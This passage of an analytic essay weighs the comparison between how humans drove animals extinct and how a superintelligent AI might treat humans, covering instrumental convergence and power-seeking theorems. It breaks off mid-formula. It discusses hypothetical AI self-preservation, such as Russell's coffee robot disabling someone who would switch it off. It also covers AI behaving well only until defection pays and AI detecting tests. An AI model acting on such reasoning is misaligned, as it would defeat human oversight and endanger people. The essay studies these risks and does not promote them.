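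### Animals that people wiped out

A species can be useful to humans and numerous and still go extinct, as the passenger pigeon did. Probably three to five billion passenger pigeons lived in North America in the early nineteenth century. Professional hunters learned by telegraph where the pigeons were nesting and sent the meat to the cities by rail. The last known bird died at the Cincinnati Zoo in 1914.

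People ate both chickens and passenger pigeons, but farmers owned the chickens. A farmer keeps some hens alive to have eggs next year, but a hunter who spared a flock of pigeons only left it for the next hunter. Usefulness protects an animal when somebody controls the supply and expects to profit from it later. If several AI systems were competing for something that people have, such as land, each might take what it could, as the hunters did, because a rival would take whatever it left.

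The great auk, a flightless seabird of the North Atlantic, nested on only a few islands, where sailors and feather traders killed it in huge numbers. Once it was rare, collectors paid more for its skin and eggs. In 1844, on Eldey, an island off Iceland, hunters supplying collectors killed the last known breeding pair.

The dodo went extinct on Mauritius less than a century after Dutch sailors landed there in 1598. The sailors ate some of the birds, but the rats, pigs and monkeys that came on ships probably did more harm by eating eggs. None of this took advanced technology. People reached New Zealand in about 1300 and hunted all nine species of moa, giant flightless birds, to extinction within roughly 150 years. There were probably no more than a few thousand people there at the time.

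The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the standard list of threatened species, counts a little over 160 bird species as extinct since 1500. Most lived on islands, and the main causes were introduced animals, hunting and habitat loss. Many other species died out before anyone could record them. Rob Cooke and colleagues estimated in 2023 that, going back to the Stone Age, humans have driven about 1,400 bird species extinct, or about one in nine.

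In almost all these cases people wanted meat, feathers or land, and nobody set out to eliminate the species. They did set out to eliminate the screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living cattle and sometimes of people. Female screwworms usually mate only once, so the American entomologist Edward Knipling proposed releasing huge numbers of sterile males to waste their matings. If N is the number of wild males, which is also the number of wild females, and S is the number of sterile males released in each generation, the next generation of wild females is

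N × N / (N + S).

Suppose there are a million wild females in a population that would otherwise stay the same size, and that workers release two million sterile males each generation. The number of wild females falls to 333,333, then 47,619, then 1,107, then less than one. The method gets more effective as the flies get rarer. The RAND team found the opposite for a plague, because the last few people are the hardest to reach.

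Over about fifty years, governments used sterile flies to clear the screwworm from the United States, Mexico and Central America. They never cleared it from South America, and it has since returned as far north as Mexico. The campaign is therefore a precedent for deliberately eliminating a species from a large region, but only partly a precedent for extinction. Governments continued for decades because the fly kept costing farmers money. An AI might have a comparable reason to get rid of people if they could switch it off or build a rival.

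### Animals that people have no use for

Gorillas are neither livestock nor, in most places, a serious nuisance. Estimates from the late 2010s put the western gorilla, by far the more numerous of the two species, at about 316,000. The population was falling by about 2.7% a year, fast enough to halve it in 25 years. Hunters kill gorillas for meat, Ebola has killed many more, and people clear their forest for mines and farms. Vox's *What if AI treats humans the way we treat animals?* points out that orangutans, another great ape, are losing their forest partly to plantations that supply palm oil for snacks such as Oreos.

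Mountain gorillas have done better. The population in the Virunga mountains, on the borders of Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, fell to about 250 in the early 1980s and has since passed 600. Rangers guard the animals, vets treat them, and tourists pay Rwanda $1,500 each to spend an hour with them. These gorillas survive largely because some people like them and others make money from the visits. The gorillas had no say in this, which is Russell's point, but here the more intelligent species is also protecting the less intelligent one.

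Few people care whether ants live or die, yet Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that there are about 20 quadrillion ants on Earth, or some 2.4 million for each person. A machine-generated summary of a Soares interview, Podcasts Distilled's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, says that humans would die as a side effect "much like ants dying under skyscrapers". But a skyscraper kills only the ants underneath it. Ants survive nearby and often move into the building soon afterwards. The comparison illustrates premise 3, the motive, well, but it doesn't support premise 5 unless the building covers the whole planet.

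An AI that had no use for humans would have no reason to keep us the way we keep chickens, though it might keep us the way we keep dogs if it happened to like us. Our position would be closer to that of the horses that engines replaced. People live in almost every climate and can eat many kinds of food, as ants do, but we are also large and slow to reproduce, like gorillas, so a human population can't recover quickly from heavy losses. Species that died out were often confined to one place, as the dodo was, whereas eight billion people are spread over six continents. A wide range doesn't guarantee survival, however, since the passenger pigeon ranged across half a continent and still died out.

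A lot depends on how much of the world the AI would change. People need air, fresh water and bearable temperatures, so they have a selfish reason to keep the planet fit for living things, and ants benefit from this however little people think about them. Machines wouldn't have the same reason. If they heated the planet as in the calculation above, humans everywhere would be in the dodo's position, with no part of the world left as it was. If the machines used only deserts or moved most of their industry into space, humans would be more like the ants next door.

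### Proof, forecast and rebuke

People use the comparison to prove that a less intelligent species can be helpless, to forecast how an AI would treat us, and to criticize how humans treat animals. Each use needs different support.

The comparison works well as proof that a less intelligent species can be helpless before a more intelligent one. One clear case is enough, and Envisioning's *Gorilla Problem* notes that gorillas have virtually no influence over their own fate. In an interview excerpted in *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, Hinton asks people how many examples they know of "a much smarter thing" being controlled by a less intelligent one. Elsewhere he has named one exception, a baby controlling its mother. But evolution gave mothers a strong wish to look after their babies, so the exception is reassuring only if somebody can give an AI a similar wish.

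Helplessness can also come from not understanding what is happening. The historian Yuval Noah Harari imagines telling a cow that it is about to die because bond prices have bankrupted the company that owns it. In Plant Based News' *Artificial Intelligence*, he says AI could create a financial system too complicated for any human to follow, and "in 10 years, we could be the cows." Harari says this could happen even if the AIs weren't evil and didn't try to destroy us. In his example, the cow dies because of a bankruptcy that nobody arranged in order to kill cows.

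The weaker side might struggle even if it could choose the stronger side's goals. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks how ants could have aligned humans with their interests. He explores the question through the imagined memoirs of humans who serve ants in various ways, and finds no completely satisfactory method.

The comparison shows that greater intelligence can end in complete control, but not that control follows as soon as the intelligence exists. For nearly all of the roughly 300,000 years that modern humans have existed, they had brains about as large as ours but little effect on gorillas. Gorillas came to depend on human decisions after people had guns, roads and a large population.

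A forecast needs much more, because somebody has to decide which animals to count. If humanity were a bird species picked at random, the record since 1500 would suggest a chance of extinction of about

160 / 11,000 ≈ 1.5%.

With Cooke's estimate, which covers a far longer period, the figure is about 12%. But the figure for birds may not apply to humans, and many surviving bird species are in decline.

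The forecast is much bleaker if humans are compared with large land animals. Palaeontologists often count an animal as large if it weighs more than 44 kilograms, as the average adult human does. Paul Koch and Anthony Barnosky reported in a 2006 review that in the last part of the Ice Age, Australia lost 88% of its genera (groups of closely related species) of large land animals, North America lost 72% and Africa only 18%. Researchers still disagree about how much hunting and the changing climate each contributed. A common explanation for Africa's low losses is that its animals evolved alongside humans and had time to adapt as the hunters improved, whereas elsewhere skilled hunters arrived suddenly. If that's right, it matters whether people would meet increasingly capable AIs one after another or a superintelligence all at once.

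The forecast could be anything from 1.5% to 88%, depending on the choice of animals, and none of these figures is an estimate of the risk from AI. A useful forecast would have to start from the AI's goals and its effects on the environment, since human goals and human effects on the environment explain why chickens fared differently from passenger pigeons, and dogs from wolves. Once those facts about the AI were known, the comparison with animals would add little.

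The moral rebuke doesn't depend on any forecast about AI, and it would be just as strong or weak if nobody ever built a superintelligence. Vox and Rise for Animals both argue that people who would be horrified to have a smarter being cage and kill them should not do the same to animals. This argument assumes that a gap in intelligence doesn't justify the treatment. Someone could reply that humans have other qualities, such as plans for their lives, that make killing them worse.

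Vox's version of the comparison weakens the forecast. Vox argues that people have never treated animals according to their intelligence, or they would stop factory-farming octopuses and keeping pigs in cages too small to turn round in. Following the political theorist Dinesh Wadiwel, it says that "we say they're stupid because we're cruel to them". If animals' supposed stupidity is only an excuse for cruelty, then an AI's greater intelligence is no reason to expect it to be cruel to us. It would need some other motive, as people had in wanting meat.

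Rise for Animals proposes a mechanism in which AI systems learn from human writing that more intelligent beings are entitled to use less intelligent ones, and later apply that idea to us. This danger is different from indifference, because the AI would have learned an attitude towards weaker beings. It is possible, but human writing also includes people's affection for their dogs, rules for wildlife reserves and campaigns for animals, including Rise for Animals' own. Which of these attitudes an AI would act on depends on how its developers train it. Someone would have to test that on AI systems, because the history of chickens can't settle it.

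## Objections to the animal comparison

The comparison with animals assumes that humans have power over whether other species live or die because humans are more intelligent. Some critics deny this. Others accept it but argue that people are in a much better position with AI than chickens are with people.

### Plants and the Late Devonian

In a 2023 essay in Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers, argued that intelligence doesn't decide which species die out. They know of no animal except humans that has wiped out a less intelligent species, while less intelligent species have often wiped out more intelligent ones. Their example is the Late Devonian, about 370 million years ago, when plants spread across the land and changed the atmosphere. This is thought to have helped cause a mass extinction that killed three quarters of all species, including many that were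 probably more intelligent than plants.

Geologists still disagree about how much of this the plants caused. On one account, the roots of early forests broke up rock and released nutrients, which rivers carried to the sea. Algae grew on the nutrients, and their decay used up the oxygen in the water.

If plants did cause an extinction, a species doesn't need intelligence to cause one, though intelligence can help. The plants had no aim and took millions of years, whereas people killed off the moa in about 150 years because they could make weapons, find the birds and teach their children to hunt them. The plants are still a worrying example, because they did their damage without fighting anything, by changing the conditions that other species needed. An industry run by machines could do much the same if its waste heat warmed the planet, and it wouldn't have to be especially clever.

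According to Richards and colleagues, one species drives another extinct in one of three ways: by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by altering its environment. They say current AI does none of these, since people supply its resources, it cannot physically hunt us, and people decide how many data centres to build. Their list leaves out introduced animals, such as the rats and pigs that helped drive the dodo extinct. An AI without a body might likewise rely on something that spreads by itself, such as a pathogen.

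No law of nature makes cleverer species eliminate less clever ones, so any argument from such a law is wrong. The five premises rely instead on an AI having both a reason to take what people depend on and the ability to do it.

### What AI needs people for

A better argument in the same essay is that AI can't operate without people to mine the metals, run the power stations, make the chips and lay the cables. Richards and colleagues say we are as fundamental to AI as oxygen-producing plants are to us, and that a superintelligence would presumably notice this and try to preserve humanity. They therefore think mutual benefit is far more likely than competition.

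A thought experiment about bees supports a similar point. In 10,000 BC, some unusually thoughtful bees worry that humans, who are becoming powerful, might destroy them on purpose or by accident. The bees are right that there is some risk. But if they understood pollination, they would see that they offer humans something hard to replace, and they might even predict that humans would one day protect them. Humans could be similarly useful to an AI, perhaps in ways that nobody has thought of yet.

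But bees' usefulness protects only some of them. In 2015 David Kleijn and colleagues reported that 2% of the bee species in the areas they studied made almost 80% of bee visits to crops. A farmer who cares only about the harvest has little reason to save the rest. Similarly, an AI that needed engineers and miners would have a reason to keep them alive, along with whoever fed them, but not necessarily eight billion people.

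More importantly, this protection lasts only as long as AI needs humans. Richards and colleagues concede that if machines did all the mining, shipping, building and repair, a superintelligent AI could perhaps decide that humans were superfluous and kill us. In 2023 they thought this was unlikely for the foreseeable future, because robotics was advancing much more slowly than software.

In late 2026, industry is still a long way from running itself. Some factories come fairly close. At Fanuc's works near Mount Fuji, robots have built other robots for more than twenty years, and some lines can run for weeks without anyone present. But people still design the lines, supply the parts and fix what breaks. The hardest things to replace may be the machines that print the most advanced chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them, and each has over 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers.

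The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. Most repeat a few movements in a space people have arranged for them. Humanoid robots are supposed to be more flexible, but market researchers estimate that manufacturers shipped fewer than 20,000 in 2025. Even if shipments rose tenfold in 2026, there would be less than one new humanoid for every 10,000 workers.

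Some rough arithmetic shows how much depends on the rate of growth. About 3.6 billion people have jobs. If the number of industrial robots kept growing by 9% a year, it would match the number of workers after

ln(3,600 / 4.7) / ln(1.09) ≈ 77 years.

If the number of robots doubled every year, reaching that total would take less than ten years. An AI might need far fewer, since much of the economy exists to feed, house and entertain people. But today's robots can't do most of the jobs that would remain, no matter how many there are.

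Richards and colleagues also find the long process of automation reassuring because each major step is a "natural checkpoint" for intervention. People could intervene, but each step would also save somebody money, and no single step would look like the moment when humans stopped being necessary. A company deciding whether to automate a copper mine will compare the cost of the robots with the cost of the miners, and probably won't ask whether an AI could now survive without humanity. The checkpoints are useful only if governments decide beforehand what to look for.

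If an AI wants to keep operating, its dependence on people is therefore a good reason to doubt that it will kill everyone by 2030, the date in Coxon's warning. Dependence is a much weaker reason to expect safety in 2060, and it gives no protection against an AI that doesn't care about its own survival or wrongly thinks it can manage without us. An AI that needs people for another twenty years has a reason to keep them alive and cooperative for that long, but that isn't a reason to care about their welfare.

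### Culture and copies

Humans also owe much of their power to accumulated knowledge rather than individual intelligence. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people dominate the planet because they learn from one another, and so build up over generations knowledge that no individual could have worked out alone.

He gives examples of clever people who lacked the right culture. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers copied them by eating nardoo, a fern, but did not prepare it the same way. Nardoo eaten that way can destroy the body's vitamin B1, and both men died. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Inuit in a small, isolated group in north-western Greenland, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows.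 They were as intelligent as before, but they did without both until other Inuit arrived about forty years later and taught them.

Henrich also has a simple model of why being sociable can matter more than being clever. Suppose that each person has a probability i of inventing something alone, and n friends to learn from. A friend who has the invention manages to pass it on half the time. In the long run, the share p of people who have it satisfies

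p = 1 − (1 − i)(1 − p/2)ⁿ.

Henrich compares "geniuses", who have a 1 in 10 chance of making an invention but only one friend, with "butterflies", who have a 1 in 1,000 chance and ten friends. In the end, 18% of the geniuses have the invention, compared with 99.9% of the butterflies.

Maciej Cegłowski, the web developer who gave the sceptical talk on Idle Words, uses the same idea against fears of superintelligence. He says that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they would need centuries to make microchips again. On this view, a superintelligence alone on a server would also be held back by having no one to help it.

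But an AI need not be alone. MIRI, Soares' institute, answers in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) that a server farm would hold a whole population of Einsteins. Each could pass on what it learned to all the others, and they would start with everything humans have written down. In a BBC interview quoted in Slovenske novice's *»Boter umetne inteligence« opozarja*, Hinton similarly said it was as if there were 10,000 people and whenever one learned something, all of them automatically knew it.

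In Henrich's model, giving each genius ten friends raises the share of geniuses who have an invention from 18% to 99.9%, the same as for the butterflies. The geniuses would also invent a hundred times as often as the butterflies. So if human power comes from culture, AI systems that can share knowledge might have more of that power than we do.

Hinton's comparison fits training better than everyday use. During training, many copies of a model can process different data, and the developers combine what they learn into one set of numbers. Those numbers usually stay fixed once a company has released the model. If one copy finds something useful while talking to a customer, the other copies won't have it unless the first can leave them a note or the company retrains the model. Notes can spread quickly, but someone or something still has to write them and judge which are correct.

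Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. Henrich's formula assumes that people invent things independently, so that one may succeed where another fails. If a thousand copies all misunderstand a problem in the same way, they may be little better than one. And some human knowledge isn't written down. Burke and Wills could see what the Yandruwandha ate but missed a step in preparing it. An AI that had read every paper on chip manufacturing might make a similar mistake because it had never learned what experienced technicians do by habit.

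The cultural account weakens the idea that a single brilliant machine could outthink humanity while cut off from the world. It makes the number of AI copies, their ability to learn from each other and their access to working industry more important than how clever any one copy is. People can observe and limit all three, at least for now, because they own the computers and the factories.

### Emus, rats and cats

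The more intelligent side in a conflict sometimes loses, and Idle Words counts Australia's 1932 campaign against emus as a victory for the birds. Farmers in Western Australia had asked the army for help with about 20,000 emus that were eating their wheat. Major G. P. W. Meredith arrived with soldiers, two machine guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition. The emus scattered into small groups whenever he opened fire, and a truck with a gun mounted on it couldn't keep up with them over rough ground. After about a month, Meredith claimed 986 kills from 9,860 rounds, and the army withdrew.

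Most of the emus survived, but Australians hadn't tried very hard to kill them. The government later switched to paying farmers a bounty for each emu, and they claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934. The mainland emus also had a continent to escape across. More than a century earlier, people without machine guns had wiped out the small kinds of emu that lived on King Island and Kangaroo Island.

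Cegłowski's other example is Stephen Hawking's cat. Hawking was far more intelligent than a cat, but he was paralysed, so he couldn't make the cat get into its carrier if it didn't want to. Cegłowski argues that an AI on a server would have the same problem, since it would have to talk people into doing what it wanted. He adds that even Einstein, who could move, would have had to use force, and his intelligence wouldn't have helped him much.

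MIRI replies that an AI could hire somebody to catch the cat, and that people are easier to influence than cats because we often act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning. That seems right, since people go to work every day for a promised salary and a cat can't be persuaded that way. Hawking could also have asked a nurse to catch the cat. The example shows that an intelligent agent that can't act physically needs helpers. This is a real weakness, but probably a smaller one for an AI dealing with humans than for a human dealing with cats.

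Rats are a better test, because people have been trying to get rid of them for centuries. No large city with many rats has managed to eliminate them. People usually succeed on islands. In 2022 Dena Spatz and colleagues counted 1,550 attempts to remove rats, cats, goats and other invasive animals from 998 islands, and 88% had worked.

One of the largest rat eradications was on South Georgia, in the South Atlantic. Between 2011 and 2015, helicopters dropped about 300 tonnes of poisoned bait over more than 1,000 square kilometres. Glaciers divided the rats into separate populations, so the team could clear one area without rats returning from the next. The poison worked slowly, which mattered because rats learn to avoid a food that makes them ill straight away. Teams with dogs then searched for survivors, and in 2018 the South Georgia Heritage Trust announced that the rats had gone. The project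 cost around £10 million.

Killing nearly all the rats on an island isn't enough to eradicate them. A 2011 operation on Henderson Island in the Pacific killed all but an estimated 60 to 80 of at least 50,000 rats, and within a few years the island was full of rats again.

People have wiped out rats on some islands by dropping poison from helicopters. City rats are no cleverer, but they survive because more rats can always move in from outside and because people won't drop poison over their own homes. An AI that still needed our cities would have to be similarly careful, but one that didn't could use methods that harmed everything else there.

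MIRI argues that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side, and cites the change in rat control from clubs and cats to traps, poison and birth control. People learned from failures like Henderson because the rats couldn't work out what had happened and warn rats elsewhere. If an AI's first attempt killed many people but not all of them, the human survivors would know what it was trying to do and could warn each other, unless it had cut off their communications. The record supports the claim that a determined and more intelligent side can usually eliminate a confined population if it has time to practise, but it gives much less support to the idea that an AI would kill everyone at the first attempt.

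### Makers, laws and mothers

People build AI systems, choose what to train them on and can test them before release. We can also pass laws about who may build them. Chickens didn't design humans, and they can't talk to us, vote or sign treaties. Any forecast based on chickens leaves out these differences, which are the ones most likely to make our future different from theirs.

A shared language lets us talk to an AI, but it also lets the AI persuade or deceive us in ways a farmer can't with a hen. Laws help mainly while the companies that build AI have to obey them. Our advantage as its designers could last much longer, if we can build an AI whose goals include our welfare even when it no longer has to obey us.

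Geoffrey Hinton, who told people to ask a chicken, now hopes to see "maternal instincts" built into AI, an idea he proposed at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He thinks companies are wrong to try to keep AI submissive, because it will be much smarter than us and will find ways round any restriction. His model is "a mother being controlled by her baby", according to Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. In December 2025 he told Zhao (2025) that he had held this view for only a few months.

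A baby can't outwit or threaten its mother, but when it cries, she gets up because she cares about it. Hinton has also considered what would happen if the AI could rewrite its own code. At the Starmus festival in Tenerife in October 2026, he said that a mother whose baby is crying may wish she could sleep, but wouldn't want to lose her maternal instinct, because she knows the baby would suffer (ABC Color, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*, 2026). An AI that really cared about people would leave that part of itself alone for the same reason. In Las Vegas he said only that "most of them" would keep the instinct, and at a later talk in Toronto he added that we would need the caring AIs to protect us from rogue ones. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports the Toronto talk and quotes him calling the proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

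Some critics object to the word "instinct". Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, points out that many mothers don't bond with their babies at once and that much of the attachment develops over time. According to TechCentral.ie, the philosopher Paul Thagard objects that a mother's care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. TechCentral.ie adds that a machine might simulate caring until its incentives changed.

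If mothers partly learn to care, that is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to teach a machine to care. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) takes this view and argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother, because people learn how to be good to others from many sources. Thagard's point is harder to answer. An AI might not need hormones to protect people reliably, just as an aeroplane doesn't need feathers to fly, but engineers understand how aeroplanes stay in the air, while nobody yet knows what would keep an AI caring. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026) notes that researchers have no reliable method of ensuring that an AI cares, and Hinton admits that he doesn't know how to do this technically.

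Other critics dislike the relationship itself. Fei-Fei Li, a leading computer vision researcher, told CNN that it was the wrong way to frame the problem and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Egan reports that Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, would rather have people and AI collaborate.

Li's complaint is about what kind of life people should accept, and Hinton could agree with much of it while thinking that the alternative is death. But she has identified a loss of control that his description obscures. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that parents try hard to keep their children safe, but we don't think of parents as under their children's control. A baby can decide when its mother gets up at night, but not where the family lives or whether to move abroad. If Hinton's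 plan worked perfectly, humans might be safe and happy, but they would still be disempowered, perhaps forever, because they would never become as capable as the AI mothering them.

Mothers also care most about their own children. An AI that felt maternal toward the citizens of one country, or the customers of one company, might be very dangerous to everyone else. To protect everyone, the instinct would have to cover all eight billion people, which has no precedent among mothers.

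A reader commenting on *Should we align AI with maternal instinct* suggests the house cat as another example of a less intelligent creature that gets its way, largely by making use of people's maternal feelings. The example is better than Hinton's in one respect, because a cat isn't its owner's child. But people already had the instinct that cats made use of, while somebody would have to build it into AI.

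Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks AI systems may already have some of what makes humans decent to each other. In his view this is mainly culture, which AI systems get from us. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argues that people are treating AI as they have often treated foreigners, as clever but ruthless barbarians who will kill us unless we enslave them. He compares this with the false claim that freed American slaves would kill everyone. He thinks AI systems may need discipline while they are immature, as children do, but could eventually be free. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) similarly proposes that people gradually relax their control as AI systems show that they are cooperative.

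Hanson is right that an AI trained on human writing isn't a stranger to us in the way a gorilla or an alien is. This weakens the animal comparison, because humans didn't learn how to behave from chickens. But freed slaves were human beings with the same emotions and needs as everyone else, and they wanted freedom for themselves. People disagree about whether an AI resembles us in the relevant ways. The culture it learns from us also includes the habit of treating outsiders as barbarians, which Hanson criticizes, and an AI might see humans as the outsiders.

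There is also evidence that absorbing a culture depends on the kind of learner. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son. Gua learned to use a spoon and obey simple requests but never learned to speak, and the Kelloggs ended the experiment after nine months. AI systems absorb far more of our culture than Gua did, which makes Hanson's hope more reasonable, but a system that can describe kindness accurately may not be kind when that requires a sacrifice.

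If humans relaxed control in return for good behaviour, an AI with bad goals that understood this would have as much reason to behave well during its childhood as one with good goals. One reader also pointed out to Hanson that children can't become unimaginably smarter than their parents, so parents get a chance to correct their mistakes.

All these proposals assume that people can decide what an AI will want, but designing an AI doesn't guarantee that. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that people might build a child machine and educate it instead of programming an adult mind. He also saw that the teacher might not understand what was happening inside the pupil, which *Formal Raising* (2026) describes as a central difficulty of modern AI. Developers reward behaviour they can observe and hope that the motives behind it are the ones they wanted.

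Chicken breeders have had the same problem. A breeder who always selects the hen that lays the most eggs in a crowded cage may end up with aggressive hens, since a hen can lay more than her neighbours by attacking them. In the 1990s William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, instead selected whole cages of hens that laid well together. Within a few generations, annual deaths in his flock fell from 68% to about 9%, and the hens laid more eggs.

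Muir's result is encouraging because it shows that a designer who rewards the wrong thing can notice the mistake and fix it. Muir could see the mistake, though, because he could count the dead hens. Hinton warned at Starmus of what he calls the "Volkswagen effect", after the company whose diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. If an AI can tell when its developers are testing it, they may keep selecting for the wrong thing without seeing the damage.

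## Whether intelligence brings a drive to dominate

Hinton wants AI to have a mother's instincts because he expects it to end up in charge. Other researchers think this fear is mistaken. They accept that machines may become cleverer than any person, but see no reason why intelligence would make a machine want to rule anybody.

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, published *Don’t Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American in September 2019. It argues that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our own past. Our primate ancestors were often violent, and intelligence helped them gain rank and leave more offspring. But in Zador and LeCun's view, intelligence itself doesn't create a wish to dominate, any more than horns do. Natural selection gave animals the urge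 to survive and breed, and then favoured whatever helped them do it. AI systems never went through that process, so Zador and LeCun see no reason for them to have a survival instinct.

Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy. Males of both species fight over females, so Zador and LeCun suggest that the drive to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. LeCun still held this view in 2024, when he told Time that, even among humans, being intelligent doesn't mean wanting to take control.

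The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. He blames the fear on a "muzzy conception of intelligence", in which people think of intelligence as a potion that grants wishes and confuse it with a will to power. In his view, intelligence is the ability to find ways to reach a goal, which is separate from having the goal. Evolution happened to give humans both reasoning and rivalry. He has joked that women are an example of an advanced intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer.

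The animals do show that intelligence and dominance do not always go together. The claim that powerful people are "rarely the smartest" is less well supported. One study found that Swedish politicians had scored well above the national average on military entrance tests, though below doctors. These results fit the claim, but they also suggest that intelligence helps people who want power to get it.

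Humans have driven many species extinct without any urge to dominate them. The sailors who helped wipe out the dodo on Mauritius, for example, had no wish to dominate it. If an AI could harm us in the same way, showing that it has no drive to dominate would not show that we are safe.

### Intelligence without any particular goal

People who warn about AI mostly agree with Pinker that intelligence and goals are separate. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defines intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and argues that more or less any level of it could go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis because it treats intelligence and goals as independent, like two axes at right angles. An AI far more intelligent than us might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay or calculate the digits of pi. LeCun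 and Zador similarly write that intelligence supplies the means and not the goal.

Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold complicated goals in its memory, and an intelligent system with an urgent goal of becoming unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

Some philosophers believe that anyone who fully understood morality would be moved to act on it. If so, a superintelligence might become good by thinking. Bostrom replies that an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever it takes to understand morality fully. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. That may be irrational, but the man could still plan well, for instance by booking painful dental work for a Tuesday.

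In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a summary of their paper, Michael Cannon and Vincent Müller say they think the word "intelligence" changes meaning partway through the extinction argument. They say an AI that escaped human control would need general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having, while the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for the narrower skill of finding means to a goal. The warning is fair, but it doesn't show that we are safe. An AI with only the narrower skill might still be dangerous if it had enough of it. An AI that did reflect on its goals might not settle on ours, since people who spend their lives thinking about what is worth wanting still disagree.

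The thesis is only about what is possible, though, so it supports fear no more than hope. A superintelligence might want to turn the Earth into computers, but it might equally want to help us, to be switched off, or to finish a crossword and then do nothing. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis doesn't make it easy to give an AI whichever goal we like. It doesn't make a bad goal likely either. Showing that a bad goal is likely would require explaining how AI systems come to have goals, and an AI that people train to do a task seems more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it could want.

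### Why control would be useful

If dominance isn't part of intelligence, an AI needs some other reason to take control. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed one in 2008, arguing that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources, unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom accepts the idea but dislikes the word "drive". Most people feel no drive to fill in their tax returns, but they do it because the trouble they would get into otherwise would interfere with almost everything else they want.

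Bostrom's version is the instrumental convergence thesis. He lists five things that would help achieve a very wide range of final goals: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, having better technology and having more resources. An AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would calculate more of them if it kept running, if nobody changed its goal, and if it had more and better computers.

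People matter here because we could switch the AI off and because our bodies and land are resources. Bostrom thinks the AI might behave well for as long as cooperating with us produced more digits. If it ever expected more digits from destroying us, its behaviour would change at once, even though its character had not. A long record of good conduct would therefore not guarantee that the good conduct would continue.

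Zador, LeCun and Stuart Russell argued about this on Facebook soon after the article came out. Russell's standard example is a robot whose only reward comes from delivering coffee. Someone nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that would disable that person. Even if the robot has no survival instinct, its best plan is to press the button, however small the risk, because it can't deliver the coffee if it's switched off.

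LeCun answered that the robot no longer has a reason to protect itself once the coffee has arrived, and that nobody competent would build a powerful machine with such an open-ended goal and no safeguards. These replies are reasonable, but by this point his disagreement with Russell had moved from whether intelligence includes a wish for power to what goals engineers will build and how reliable the safeguards will be. We can't learn much about these engineering questions from orangutans.

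Limiting the goal is harder than it looks. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could count them again in case of a mistake, then build better equipment to count them a third time. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but always a little. The AI would stop only if checking meant giving up something it cared about, or if it had something better to do.

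Even so, Bostrom doesn't claim that every agent would try to acquire everything. An agent without easy ways of getting resources may find that they aren't worth the effort, and one with equally powerful rivals may have nothing left to take. Intelligence isn't always worth having either. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its brain.

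### The power-seeking theorems

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to replace such examples with proofs. A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They asked what optimal policies have in common when nobody knows what the rewards are.

Suppose an AI can either shut down, which leads to one end state, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. Each end state lasts forever and has a fixed reward. Draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution. Each end state then has the same chance of having the highest reward, so the probability that staying on is optimal is

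3 / (3 + 1) = 3/4.

With 999 end states available to an AI that stays on, the probability rises to 99.9%.

The result doesn't depend on any particular distribution. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The largest reward goes to shutdown in 6 of these and to another state in 18, which is again three quarters. Turner and colleagues use this kind of count in their proofs. When they say that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean that at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour it as favour the alternative.

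They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state s is

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

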